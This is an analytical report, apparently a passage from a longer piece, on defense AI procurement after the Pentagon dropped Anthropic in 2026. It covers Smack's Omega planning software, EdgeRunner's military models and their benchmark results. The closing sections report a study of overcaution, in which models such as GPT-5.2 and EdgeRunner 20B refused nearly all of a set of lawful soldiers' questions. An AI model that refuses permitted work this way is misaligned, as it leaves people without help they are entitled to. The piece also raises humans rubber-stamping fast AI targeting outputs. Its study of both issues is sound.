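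Smack may have announced old contracts again, in which case they predate the ban and are no evidence of its effect. This seems more likely than both customers having signed a second contract, since a company would normally describe follow-on contracts as such. If the contracts are new business, the Marines, who had had a working prototype since October 2025, were paying for more prototyping instead of buying the product. The contracts' value is also unclear, because "more than seven figures" strictly means at least $10 million, but people often use it for anything over $1 million.

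Smack Technologies raised $61 million in new money in August, after the ban, but few of the investors were the newcomers that Reuters had described in April. Of the eleven named in the company's *Smack Raises $61 Million Series B to Bring Intelligent Autonomy* (2026), nine had already backed it by March, and only Nomi Capital and Sapphire Ventures were new.

Existing investors can ask to see a company's order book, so their decision to invest more is some evidence that the interest in the spring was real. It is weaker evidence that the ban attracted people who would otherwise have ignored Smack. Investors were putting tens of billions of dollars into defense technology in 2026, according to The Next Web, so Smack might have raised a second round that year anyway.

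Smack's clearest new military business is its agreement with SOCOM, which is paying for a prototype of Omega. The agreement came about six months after Markoff reported the command's interest. DefenseScoop describes Smack's earlier contracts with the Marines, Air Force and Navy as prototyping work too. So with two months of 2026 left, Smack had a fourth customer for prototypes but was still waiting for production to start.

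### EdgeRunner's trial and its Navy approval

EdgeRunner sold its software to the Space Force through the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, a catalog of vetted products run by the Pentagon's AI office. The contract covered installing the software on the service's IL5 network and building assistants for particular jobs, including one for acquisition staff, who buy equipment. This is desk work, quite different from the intelligence analysis for which the military had mainly used Claude.

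The six-month trial, under a contract that Saltsman suspected the ban had hurried along, ended in early October. No renewal or larger contract had become public by early December. That doesn't mean the trial failed, since companies don't announce every contract and an office on a stopgap budget has reason to put off new purchases.

The Navy's approval is the strongest evidence in the table of an actual speedup. EdgeRunner announced it less than eight weeks after Reuters reported the three-month timetable. Saltsman credited the "urgency and execution" of the Naval Information Warfare Center, the Navy's engineering organization for networks and software.

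The usual 18 months or more may not be a fair comparison for EdgeRunner, because its software runs on the customer's own machines and the company could probably skip much of the infrastructure work required of cloud providers for IL6. It would be better to compare how long the same Navy reviewers took to review other on-device software before and after the ban, but those times are not public.

The approval makes a sale easier but does not commit the military to buying anything. The Navy also added EdgeRunner's software to its registry of approved applications, which lets Navy programs use it with Secret data if they decide to pay for it. A few months later, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Electronic Performance Support System (EPSS)* (2026), the Navy's information-warfare command, NAVWAR, invited proposals for a similar product, an AI assistant to help sailors operate and maintain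 tactical networks. The assistant must work offline and would ideally take up less than eight gigabytes of storage on an ordinary computer.

EdgeRunner's products are close to that description, but the Navy opened the competition to other companies, with replies due by 17 September. The Navy's stated reason for the request was that traditional training can't keep up with software updates, a problem it would have had whichever company supplied its frontier models.

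EdgeRunner deepened its relationship with the Army. In August it and the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center presented a joint model, EdgeRunner-Camo, according to 商傳媒's *美國陸軍聯手 EdgeRunner AI 軍用 AI 模型錯誤率驟降近四成* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. They trained it on data drawn from records of 1.4 million conversations with CamoGPT, an older military chatbot. Few companies get access to data like that. The report gives no contract value.

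The investors who approached EdgeRunner don't seem to have put money in. Its most recent known round is the $12 million that GeekWire reported in 2025, less than a year after a $5.5 million seed round. So the ban doesn't seem to have helped every small military AI company raise money, though Smack's funding nearly tripled after it.

### Where Claude's work went

Most of the replacement business went to companies much larger than the startups. The Pentagon had begun lining up an alternative to Claude before its final break with Anthropic. On 23 February Axios reported that xAI had agreed to let the military use its Grok models on classified systems, a report Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cited in a July letter to Hegseth. OpenAI's agreement followed at the end of that week in February.

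On 1 May the Pentagon announced a much broader set of agreements to put commercial AI on classified networks. News reports differ on how many companies were involved. *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) both give the number as seven.

The Pentagon cleared eight companies to deploy their AI on classified networks. Its morning press release named seven: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection AI and SpaceX, which had merged with xAI. Oracle joined a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The current version of the release, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists all eight.

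A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies had signed contracts, while others were still working out the details. The announcements left out when the models would become available and how much, if anything, the companies would be paid. Two months later, Warren was still asking for the terms. The agreements therefore show which companies the department chose, but not how much of Anthropic's business each one got.

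The Pentagon approved the eight companies for the networks where Claude had been the only frontier model. The approvals cover IL6 and "IL7", a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems. EdgeRunner's Navy approval goes no higher than Secret. Martin's report also described ChatGPT and the other companies' systems as the replacements for Claude on classified networks.

There is good evidence that the dispute with Anthropic influenced the agreements with the eight companies. On the day of the announcement, Emil Michael told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and that the one partner hadn't wanted to work with the department on its terms, so the department had found several. No official has linked the dispute so directly to a contract with Smack or EdgeRunner.

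Reflection was the only startup among them. Former Google DeepMind researchers founded it in 2024, the same year as Smack and EdgeRunner. By May it had neither a commercial product nor a publicly released model. Warren asked Hegseth why the department had picked it. One reason may be that Michael wanted open-source models as well as proprietary ones, an effort he called new for the department.

Reflection's place on the list shows that the Pentagon was willing to take a risk on a young company that had produced little. But Reflection had raised $2 billion from investors including NVIDIA. That was about forty times what Smack and EdgeRunner had raised combined by then. The company was also building a large general-purpose language model, so it was more like Anthropic than like either startup.

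### How the sums compare

Smack's SOCOM agreement is worth at most $7.5 million, less than 4 percent of the $200 million ceiling on Anthropic's two-year agreement. Scale AI, which supplies data and AI tools to the military, won a $500 million Pentagon contract in 2026, five times the size of its previous one, according to The Next Web.

Several less famous companies also won much larger awards than Smack. SOCOM, the same command, awarded Beacon AI $50 million over four years for software that helps pilots make decisions (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Contract Will Give Military Pilots Access to More AI*, 2026). In July, Agile Defense won a $100 million OTA to provide AI tools and training to the commands that defend North America (Jamison, *Agile Defense Lands $100M OTA for Workforce AI Tool*, 2026). In October, a company called Air won an Army contract worth up to $200 million over five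 years for software that tracks readiness (Edwards, *Air Books $200M DOW Contract for Army NGC2*, 2026).

These comparisons are rough because some of the sums are ceilings, which the military may never spend in full, and the contracts buy different things over different periods. Still, Beacon's contract with SOCOM averages $12.5 million a year, more than the total value of Smack's SOCOM agreement. Bloomberg Government reported Beacon's contract on 14 April, five days after the Reuters story. SOCOM was probably preparing a four-year award of that size before the ban, and Beacon's flight assistant doesn't replace Claude. SOCOM evidently had reasons other than the ban to buy AI from specialized companies.

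Smack also faces an established product at its best-known customer, the Marine Corps. In August 2025 the Marines completed a deal for a license that gives every Marine access to the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command and targeting software, according to the Corps' announcement, *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*. That is a much bigger commitment than a prototype. If the Marines buy Omega, they will probably have to make it work alongside Maven.

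Smack's small contracts could still lead to large ones. If a company wins a prototype OTA in a competition and completes the work successfully, the military can award it a production contract without another competition. In its call for proposals, the Navy warns bidders that the production contract could be "significantly larger" than the prototype agreement. Sphinx Defense followed a similar path. After two earlier prototyping phases, the Space Force gave it a $287 million OTA in July to develop software for planning satellite communications, according to Edwards (2026), in *Sphinx Defense Books $287M Space Force ESS Mission Planning OTA Agreement*. The $7.5 million is a fair measure of what SOCOM was prepared to risk on Omega in October, but it is a poor guide to what Omega might eventually earn.

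### Other reasons for the hurry

The Pentagon was already spending more on fast purchases before it fell out with Anthropic, so the ban was not the only reason it was buying AI quickly. Its APFIT program pays to put new technology into production sooner than the regular budget would allow. In December 2025 the War Department announced that the program's awards for fiscal 2026 averaged more than $30 million and that one reached $49.7 million, just short of the legal limit. The Marines received $20 million for an unmanned ground vehicle.

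Such funding could explain how the Marines hoped to field Omega before their own production funds arrived, although there is no public evidence that Smack received any. EdgeRunner's Space Force contract is tied even more closely to procurement reform. The company said it supports an effort to "modernize and accelerate the acquisitions process" with AI, so the customer was an office trying to speed up its own purchasing.

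The AI Acceleration Strategy, which the department launched on 12 January, is another possible explanation. The official release on the May agreements credits that strategy and doesn't mention Anthropic, whereas Michael stressed the dispute when he spoke to CNBC the same day. The two explanations are compatible, since the strategy called for more AI on classified networks and the dispute changed who would supply it.

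The individual services had plans too. In early March, the Army announced Project Aria, an effort to develop AI tools for soldiers' particular jobs, according to Defense One. It was already preparing the project while the Pentagon was expelling Anthropic. The U.S. Marine Corps has Project Dynamis, which tests commercial technology, including AI, in exercises with the other services. In one exercise, Marines and soldiers coordinated artillery and long-range fires, which is very close to the problem Smack is trying to solve.

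Neither the strategy nor procurement reform fits the timing of Smack's story well. Both were under way by January, but by Markoff's account the Marines' urgency began only after the dispute became public. If those policies had been enough, the calls should have started sooner, so something that happened around the end of February probably made a difference.

According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the war with Iran began on 28 February. That was the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, so any comparison of the months before and after the ban also compares peacetime with wartime.

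The war explains interest in Smack and EdgeRunner at least as well as the ban does. Officers in a war have an obvious reason to want faster strike planning. Iran targeted an Amazon data center in Bahrain, Defense One reported. Sherman Williams, who invests in defense startups, told the publication that a model "85% as capable" that works on a poor battlefield network is better than GPT-5 in a data center that troops can't reach. Switching from Claude to ChatGPT would satisfy the ban but leave troops dependent on remote data centers, whereas Smack and EdgeRunner both sell software that runs locally.

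Since the dates can't separate the effect of the ban from that of the war, comparing offices that relied on Claude in February with those that had never used it would be more useful. If the ban drove the interest in startups, the offices that lost Claude should have contacted startups more than the others did. If the war drove it, the increase should be largest among units involved in the fighting, whether or not they had used Claude. The most informative offices would be those that used Claude but had no part in the war.

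Procurement reform should have helped companies that sell drones and radios as well as those that sell AI, so testing its effect means comparing AI with other products. If the Navy approved all kinds of software faster in the spring of 2026, EdgeRunner's quick approval had little to do with Anthropic. The Pentagon has the records to check this, including application and approval dates, but hasn't released them.

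European militaries were also spending heavily on battlefield AI in 2026, The Next Web reported, and no one had ordered them to stop using Claude. Their spending suggests that companies like Smack would have had a good year even if Anthropic and the Pentagon had reached an agreement. The comparison is rough, because European militaries were worried about Russia.

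## How Smack's planning software is said to work

Almost everything public about Omega, Smack's planning software, comes from Smack. The fullest description is in Military Times, whose reporter watched a 14-minute demonstration video that the company usually reserves for general officers. Markoff has added details in interviews. Because Smack chose what to show, the video is weak evidence of how well Omega's plans would work in a war, though it is good evidence of what the company is trying to build.

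### What the video shows

A commander uploads intelligence and planning documents to give Omega the background to an operation, then narrows the problem by selecting factors such as units and boundaries. Omega generates high-level plans and detailed workflows, and offers options with the pros and cons of each. Markoff said the results look like what a human planner would produce, and that users can adjust them.

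Smack wants Omega to list targets and work out how to sequence strikes over a month or two to steadily weaken an enemy force. Once the operation begins, the commander can follow it in the software and change the plan as new intelligence reports, inventory lists or weather forecasts arrive.

The video covers everything from planning months ahead to decisions in the moment. Smack first prototyped this work separately with the Marines, the Air Force and the Navy, and by early 2026 it was combining the different timescales in one workflow. That might help with decisions like those Markoff faced in Mosul, where he had thousands of potential targets and few weapons. He often held munitions back in case a more important target appeared, whereas software that considered only the next few minutes would have used them.

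A war with China or Russia would make the problem much larger. Markoff told Cerebral Valley that US forces could no longer count on controlling the air. They would have to open a gap in enemy air defenses, strike and get out before it closed, then do it again. Each of these "pulses" might combine aircraft, sensors and supplies from around the world, with munitions landing within ten seconds of their planned times. He said planning one now takes three to four days, and he wants to cut that to minutes or seconds.

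Alpha, the forearm display, would bring some of this planning to troops who can't reach their commanders. *Defense startup raises $61 million to put AI into a wrist-worn display* (Terrill, 2026) describes a flexible screen that would show enemy positions and suggest what to do next. The software would store the commander's goal, the reasons for it and any agreements with neighboring units, so that a cut-off unit could still act in line with the wider plan. Markoff prefers a forearm screen to a headset partly because eyewear fogs up in the jungle.

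Alpha is at a much earlier stage than Omega. On 1 September Terrill reported that Alpha had been in development for about four months and that Markoff expected a working prototype within a year. Smack had already listed Alpha as a product in March, so the four months probably refer to the hardware. The picture with the article was a computer rendering.

### A small delivery problem

In its video, Smack compares Omega's task to Amazon's problem of getting packages from a depot to customers' doors. A small invented example shows why this is difficult. Three vans must each deliver one parcel, and the table gives the driving time in minutes for each pairing of van and parcel.

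| | Parcel 1 | Parcel 2 | Parcel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van A | 10 | 12 | 30 |
| Van B | 12 | 40 | 35 |
| Van C | 25 | 30 | 20 |

The obvious method is to repeatedly choose the fastest remaining pair of van and parcel. Van A takes parcel 1 in 10 minutes, then van C takes parcel 3 in 20. That leaves van B with parcel 2, which takes 40 minutes, for a total of 70.

The best plan sends van A to parcel 2, van B to parcel 1 and van C to parcel 3, for a total of 44 minutes. Van A's trip is two minutes longer than in the first plan, but van B's is 28 minutes shorter. Nobody can find this plan by judging each pair separately, because the effect of sending van A to parcel 1 on the total time depends on which trips the other vans must then make.

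With three vans there are only six possible plans to check, but with ten there are more than 3.6 million. Mathematicians have known since the 1950s how to find the best one for this kind of problem without checking every plan.

The example also shows what Smack means by repairing a plan. Suppose a flooded road raises van A's trip to parcel 2 from 12 minutes to 50. In the best plan now, which takes 70 minutes, vans A and B swap parcels while van C carries on as before. In an air operation, leaving the other aircraft's schedules unchanged would matter a great deal, because changing one aircraft's timing can disrupt the tankers and escorts that support it.

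A simple table leaves out some of the complications of strike planning. Some tasks must happen a set number of seconds before others, a target may need several weapons at once, and a missile fired today isn't available next week. Exact methods can be too slow for problems like these, so planners often have to accept a good answer in time rather than the best one.

### The parts inside Omega

Markoff told DefenseScoop that Omega uses a set of small, specialized models, with methods "ranging from classical planning algorithms to deep reinforcement learning".

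A classical planning algorithm starts with a goal and a list of possible actions, with what each one requires and changes. It then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. If bombers need fuel on the way, for example, the tanker has to take off first. The algorithms Smack uses are deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same plan, and Markoff says people can trace how the algorithms reached it.

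In the late 1990s, the US Army and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began funding similar software, a program called CADET. It turned a commander's outline into a detailed battle plan and then wargamed the plan to check whether it was feasible, according to *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016). CADET broke large tasks into smaller ones using rules that experts had supplied. It also predicted enemy reactions and set aside time and resources to counter them, as *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (2015) explains, but it didn't guarantee the best possible plan.

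Reinforcement learning is trial and error in a simulation. A program tries an action, receives a score and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network stores what the program has learned. A delivery company could train such a program on thousands of simulated days of traffic jams and late orders until it learned, say, to keep one van near the depot. The training is slow, but the finished model answers quickly, which is probably how Omega could repair a plan in seconds. But there is usually no proof that the model's answer is the best one, and it is harder to trace how the model reached it.

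Smack's models are small enough to run on a unit's own computers. Headquarters sets limits for each location. If communications fail, the local software keeps planning within those limits, and it sends data back when the connection returns.

Omega also uses another company's large language model, but only in "limited instances", according to Markoff. He said Smack grounds the model's answers in the company's own "context graph", presumably a structured record of units, targets and how they relate. He didn't name the model or say what it does, but it could plausibly read the documents that a commander uploads.

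### Could a chatbot do the same job?

Markoff says commercial language models are the wrong tool for this work. Models like Claude "have no way to optimize between those goals", he told reporters in a call that Defense One covered in March. He also said they can't do the detailed time and space calculations needed to decide which munitions should be where, and when.

He has a point about a chatbot working alone. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, predicting what should come next, and that process doesn't guarantee that it will search through the possible plans. Current frontier models would solve the three-van problem easily. But with hundreds of aircraft and thousands of timing rules, a model that relied on text alone could produce a plausible plan that was far from the best or broke a rule.

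But frontier models can now write a program that describes the problem, run a standard optimization algorithm on it and report the result, instead of doing the calculation in text. For the table above, the algorithm would return 44 minutes every time. Markoff's claim is therefore too strong for a model that can use such tools. Omega also combines a language model with planning algorithms, although Smack gives the language model a minor role.

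A better argument for Smack is that an algorithm can produce a useful plan only if the problem is described correctly. If a general-purpose model writes the description and leaves out that two aircraft need the same tanker, the algorithm will solve the wrong problem. Smack's possible advantages are its experts' knowledge of such details, its simulation and its ability to work without a connection. It is unclear how much these help, because nobody has published a comparison between Omega and a frontier model with the same data and a good optimizer.

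### What "15 minutes" measures

Reuters didn't say which steps the Marine Corps prototype's 15 minutes included. The figure could cover only the computer's work, or everything from uploading documents to a commander's approval.

Smack's other descriptions don't settle the question because they give different times. The notes for Robots and Red Tape's *Decision Dominance* (2026), a January podcast with co-founder Clint Alanis, describe a cut from "weeks to minutes". In March Smack Technologies promised planning "in seconds across all time horizons". By August it was promising campaign plans in minutes and updates in seconds. The video's length doesn't show how long planning takes either, since the video covers carrying out a plan as well as making it, and an editor could have cut any waiting.

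The 15 minutes is most likely the time it takes to produce a draft. Markoff told Military Times that Omega generates the plan automatically and then lets people adjust it, so at least some of the human work comes afterward.

*Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) describes an experiment in which the program CADET ran for less than two minutes per plan, and a person then spent about 20 minutes reviewing and editing the result. A vendor could have truthfully advertised two minutes, although a usable plan took about 22. A plan for a month of strikes would probably take much longer to check.

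The human process also includes work that Omega may not replace. Suppose, for illustration, that a month of planning consists of ten days of drafting and twenty days of gathering intelligence, consulting other commands and getting approval. Cutting the drafting to 15 minutes would save about a third of the month, which is valuable, but a commander would still wait about three weeks for a plan.

### Training for a war that hasn't happened

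Reinforcement learning needs a realistic simulation, but there are no data from a modern war between major powers involving the United States. Markoff acknowledges this: "There is no training set for World War Three, right?" His answer is to build one from expert knowledge.

Smack's staff interview people with military experience and combine what they learn with models of how aircraft, weapons and sensors behave. They use this to create a scenario, which Markoff compares to a movie. The experts go through it frame by frame and mark anything that would never happen. After several rounds of corrections, Smack generates thousands of variations for its models to train on.

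This is a sensible way to begin without data, but if the experts are wrong about how China would defend an island, thousands of variations on their scenario will repeat the mistake and the model will learn it. Detailed physics could correct some errors, but Markoff says simulating everything precisely, especially what sensors can detect, would take too much computing. Smack therefore has to decide where to trust the experts and where to let the models look for something better. It also keeps hiring people with recent experience because, as Markoff says of himself, veterans' knowledge goes out of date.

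The score used in training is another possible weakness. Smack hasn't said publicly what its models are scored on. A score that counts destroyed targets and lost aircraft might miss other things a commander cares about, such as civilian deaths, the risk of nuclear escalation or the need to keep missiles for next month. Smack answers that the commander sets the goals and chooses among options. That helps if the options differ in ways the commander cares about, but if the same incomplete score produced all of them, the best plan may not be among them.

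An enemy could also feed Omega false information. Markoff said Smack checks new data before any model learns from it, and can retrain one small model without changing the others. Those precautions protect the training, but a well-trained model could still plan a strike on a convincing decoy unless someone also questioned the live data.

### How much time people would have to check

The Next Web also warned that when software recommends targets this quickly, a person may officially remain "in the loop" but end up "rubber-stamping outputs that arrive too quickly to interrogate".

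How serious this is depends on how much time people have. If staff have a month to prepare a campaign and Omega drafts it in 15 minutes, they could spend most of the month checking it. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* similarly argued that CADET would speed up routine planning and give commanders more time for judgment. But commanders would have to choose to use the time that way, and an officer under pressure to move faster than the enemy may not. For immediate decisions, Markoff says people have only a few seconds. Nobody can properly review a complicated plan in that time, so the real check would have to come earlier, when headquarters sets the limits.

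Smack says it keeps people in control. Markoff told Terrill that Alpha is meant to inform the person wearing it, not to have AI make the decisions. But in the company's August press release, he said he wanted "the entire decision-making process to become more autonomous". He called for keeping humans where they are "ethically and strategically valuable" and removing them elsewhere. The release didn't specify which steps should keep humans, and it described Alpha as serving autonomous systems as well as troops.

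### No public independent test

No independent test of Omega is public. Reuters called the Marine Corps prototype successful but didn't give the criteria for success. The services that pay for Smack's prototypes have presumably done their own evaluations, and SOCOM's decision to buy one is a modest sign that officials liked the software.

Planning software can be usefully tested in peacetime. CADET's developers had nine serving US officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, grade plans for five scenarios. Some plans came from CADET and some from human staffs, all in the same visual style. CADET's plans had the higher average grade in two scenarios and the lower in two, and they tied in one. The test was small and measured the officers' opinions of the plans, not whether the plans would have worked, but no one has published as much evidence about Omega.

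Even a student's planning tool has had a public trial. The Naval Postgraduate School describes a tool by Marine Captain Ryan Helm that recommends landing sites and routes based on where the enemy can see and shoot. For his thesis, Helm tested it against an air assault course at Camp Pendleton in California. The Marines could test Omega in a similar way by giving it the scenario from an exercise their staff had already planned, then asking officers to grade both plans without knowing which one was Omega's.

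## What tests of military language models found

Unlike Smack, EdgeRunner has published test results for its software. In October 2025, four months before the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, EdgeRunner reported that a model small enough to run on a laptop had matched GPT-5, then one of the best models, on military questions. In March 2026, it reported that the same model refused to answer almost every question in a set that Army veterans had written to test models for refusals.

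### How EdgeRunner made its model

*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how EdgeRunner's researchers further trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 1.6 million questions and answers drawn from military documents and websites.

Other language models wrote this material. One summarized each document. A second wrote several questions and answers at a time, using the summary and one chunk of the document. A third checked each pair, fixed small faults such as bad formatting, and discarded the pairs it couldn't fix. For example, they might use a manual on river crossings to produce a question about how much weight a bridge can bear, with the manual's figure as the answer.

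Training like this mainly teaches a model facts and terms. When the researchers added step-by-step reasoning to the data, the results got worse. They suspected that plain questions and answers worked best because the training was meant to add knowledge rather than improve reasoning.

EdgeRunner's application lets a user ask about a chosen document and get an answer that cites the relevant passage. Intel's *Enhancing Defense Capabilities with Edge AI Technology*, a brochure from a hardware partner, says that a medic's device reveals less about the medic's location if it sends no data. In April 2026 EdgeRunner introduced an agent, a program that carries out complex tasks by itself, according to Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026).

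Running a model locally also avoids usage fees. FitzGerald and colleagues estimated that a cloud model checking a data feed every minute would cost $14,454 per user each year. But local models can be slow on cheaper machines. The OpenAI model that EdgeRunner started from produced 95 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second on a high-end MacBook Pro but only 23 on a MacBook Air, compared with 155 for GPT-5 over the internet.

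### The comparison with GPT-5

The researchers compared their model with GPT-5 on four sets of questions. A former Army cyber expert wrote the cyber set from scratch. AI helped write the other three, and three Army officers checked them. Both models answered each set at low, medium and high reasoning effort (how much a model works through a problem before answering), for a total of 12 comparisons. A separate language model graded the answers.

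EdgeRunner's model won three of the 12 comparisons and lost two. The researchers counted the other seven as ties because the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

EdgeRunner keeps the actual scores private and publishes only relative errors. If GPT-5 gets 10 percent of the questions wrong, 32 percent more error means EdgeRunner's model gets 13.2 percent wrong, not 42 percent. If GPT-5 gets only 1 percent wrong, EdgeRunner's model gets 1.32 percent wrong, a difference few users would notice.

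The paper measures every result against GPT-5 at medium effort. The table converts those figures to compare the two models at the same setting and shows how many more or fewer errors EdgeRunner's model made.

| Test set | Questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms (mostly infantry) | 180 | 5% fewer (tie) | 27% fewer (tie) | 35% fewer (win) |
| Combat medic | 446 | 8% fewer (tie) | 32% more (tie) | 69% more (loss) |
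| Cyber operations | 142 | 24% more (tie) | 39% more (tie) | 9% fewer (tie) |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | 5% more (loss) | 5% fewer (win) | 5% fewer (win) |

Five percent fewer errors counts as a win and 39 percent more counts as a tie because the tests differ in size. With 5,000 questions, luck mostly evens out, so even a small difference stands out. The cyber test has only 142. The margins of error in the paper suggest that GPT-5 at medium effort missed at most about six of those, so a model with 39 percent more errors would have missed about eight, and a difference of two questions could easily be luck.

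The same small numbers also mean that the test could have missed a big difference. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, the cyber result is consistent with EdgeRunner's model making anywhere from half as many mistakes as GPT-5 to more than twice as many. A tie here therefore doesn't show that the models are equally good.

FitzGerald and colleagues nevertheless wrote that, with two exceptions, their model "matches or exceeds GPT-5 task performance with 95%+ statistical significance". That is fair for the three wins, but failing to find a difference on the other tests doesn't establish with 95 percent confidence that there is none. To show parity, they would have had to choose a gap small enough not to matter, say 10 percent more errors, and then show that the real gap was smaller. The headline of EdgeRunner AI's press release, *EdgeRunner Achieves GPT 5 Level Performance For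 Key Military Tasks*, left out the two exceptions.

One of those exceptions was the medic test at high effort, where EdgeRunner's model made 69 percent more errors. Medics who lose contact with headquarters are among the people an offline assistant should help most, and a wrong answer could kill a patient.

The result on general military knowledge is the most impressive, because the test had 5,000 questions and a model that fits on a laptop scored about the same as GPT-5. But a pipeline like the one that generated the model's training data also drafted the questions. The researchers removed questions that closely overlapped with the training data, but the test probably still favored a model trained on thousands of similar ones. GPT-5 also seems to have answered without looking anything up, whereas in practice the military could let it consult the manual.

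Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because EdgeRunner wrote the tests and keeps them private, citing national security. It does invite service members and government civilians to ask for an audit.

### What other teams found

The closest thing to an outside check comes from South Korea, where Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *SALUTE*, trained a model on US military doctrine and defense news. The model has 8 billion parameters, less than half as many as EdgeRunner's. They compared it with GPT-5 on questions drawn from passages they had kept out of the training data. Their model got 86.0 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, and GPT-5 got 92.2 percent. On open questions, which another model graded out of 100, their model scored 64.5 and GPT-5 scored 72.3.

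Before the extra training, the Korean team's model had scored 72.0 percent on multiple choice and 56.0 percent on open questions. Training closed about 70 percent of the gap with GPT-5 on the first and about half on the second. GPT-5 may have had an advantage, since the researchers used it to filter the questions. Some of the team work for Hanwha Systems, a defense company that paid for most of the research, but they had no obvious reason to make their own model look worse than GPT-5. Their result makes it plausible that a larger model like EdgeRunner's could match GPT-5 on some tests of doctrine, but it also suggests that EdgeRunner would struggle to do so on all of them.

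Matching GPT-5 is also a much weaker result than it was in October 2025. A year later, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) tested 20 newer models in *MA-Bench*. GPT-5.4, a successor to the model EdgeRunner used for comparison, came fifteenth, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came fifth.

MA-Bench also tests work closer to the intelligence analysis that the military assigned to Claude. Each of its ten invented crises comes with ten to twelve documents, including orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes, some of which conflict. The model has to write a brief for mission analysis, the step in which a military staff defines the problem before proposing a plan. Experts wrote 1,257 specific requirements for the ten briefs, and another model checks which ones each brief meets.

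The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. Across the main group of models, briefs met 58 percent of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, but only 33 percent when the model had to infer it. Most failures were omissions. In a scenario about Cuba, Claude Opus 5 referred to "willing regional partners" although the documents named seven governments. The phrase is correct, but an officer would have to check the documents to find out which embassies to call.

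Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model about one and a half times the size of EdgeRunner's, came last with 38 percent. Military training might have helped it with terms and formats, but probably less with inference, and EdgeRunner's own experiments with reasoning data give little reason for optimism. The doctrine tests are therefore weak evidence of whether a small model could take over the analysis that Claude used to do.

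Human planners didn't write any briefs for comparison, so nobody knows whether 62 percent is better or worse than a real staff would manage. Scale AI, which employs most of the researchers, also sells AI to the military. But it has released the documents, the requirements and the graded briefs, so EdgeRunner or one of its customers could run the same test.

EdgeRunner also has a newer model than its 2025 one, built with the Army's AI center in August 2026. It cut errors by up to 37 percent on six new Army tests, according to the announcement in Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*. That figure is the best of the six results, and the announcement doesn't name the model used for comparison. The Army helped create the tests, so they are probably closer to what soldiers need than the company's earlier ones.

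### Which models refuse soldiers' questions

A model can refuse a question it could answer because it classifies the request as unsafe or against policy. Soldiers are likely to encounter such refusals often, since their work involves weapons, explosives and terrorist tactics.

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often language models refuse soldiers' questions. Army veterans, led by one who had spent 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without using AI. They aimed for questions that soldiers would ask fairly often but that a model was likely to refuse. The researchers put these to 31 public models and three of EdgeRunner's own.

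The researchers first searched each response for phrases such as "I can't". If they found one, another model classified the response as a refusal, an evasive answer or an admission of not knowing the answer. They counted blank responses separately because these probably came from filters outside the model, which a supplier can remove more easily. An evasive response that used none of the listed phrases would have counted as an answer, so the true share of useful answers may be lower than the study found.

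The table gives some of the results. The percentages don't add up to 100 because it leaves out evasions, blanks and admissions of ignorance.

| Model | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.8% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| EdgeRunner Medium | 33.8% | 63.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.1% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4 | 45.1% | 42.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.2% | 4.2% |
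| EdgeRunner 20B | 96.7% | 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.0% | 3.0% |

The company had compared EdgeRunner 20B with GPT-5 five months earlier. Training on military documents had barely changed how often the model refused, since the OpenAI model it was built on refused 97.0 percent of the questions. EdgeRunner Medium, which the company built on a model from the French firm Mistral, refused about a third. So the starting model mattered far more than the military training. The company later cut the 20B model's refusals substantially, with a small loss of accuracy on other military tasks.

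EdgeRunner sells military models, so it benefits if public models look useless to soldiers. That is a reason to be wary of how it chose the questions, but the company also published a very poor result for its own product, which makes the measurements easier to trust.

The veterans picked questions that models were likely to refuse, so these percentages don't show how often soldiers meet refusals in daily work. That depends on how common such questions are, which nobody has published. If they made up one in 100 military questions and models answered all the others, Claude Opus 4.5 would refuse fewer than one question in 200, and GPT-5.2 about one in 100. If they made up half of a unit's questions, GPT-5.2 would refuse about half of everything it was asked and be of little use to the unit.

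### Was Claude the restrictive choice?

In EdgeRunner's study, GPT-5.2 refused requests more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5, even though Anthropic had insisted on limits and OpenAI had accepted any lawful purpose.

The researchers also tried two larger sets of AI-written questions. On 1,500 variations of the veterans' questions, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 29.3 percent and GPT-5.2 refused 80.5 percent. On 1,047 less realistic questions, the gap was smaller, with Claude refusing 76.8 percent and GPT-5.2 refusing 89.7 percent. Grok 4, from xAI, tied with Claude on the veterans' questions and refused less often on the other two sets. Claude's refusal rates were near those of its other big competitors, and if anything, OpenAI's models were the unusual ones.

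A supplier can agree to every lawful use and still deliver a model that refuses lawful questions. Most of a soldier's questions about explosives or enemy tactics would involve neither of the uses that Anthropic had ruled out. An officer who moved from Claude to ChatGPT in the spring of 2026 might have been permitted more uses under the contract but received fewer answers from the model.

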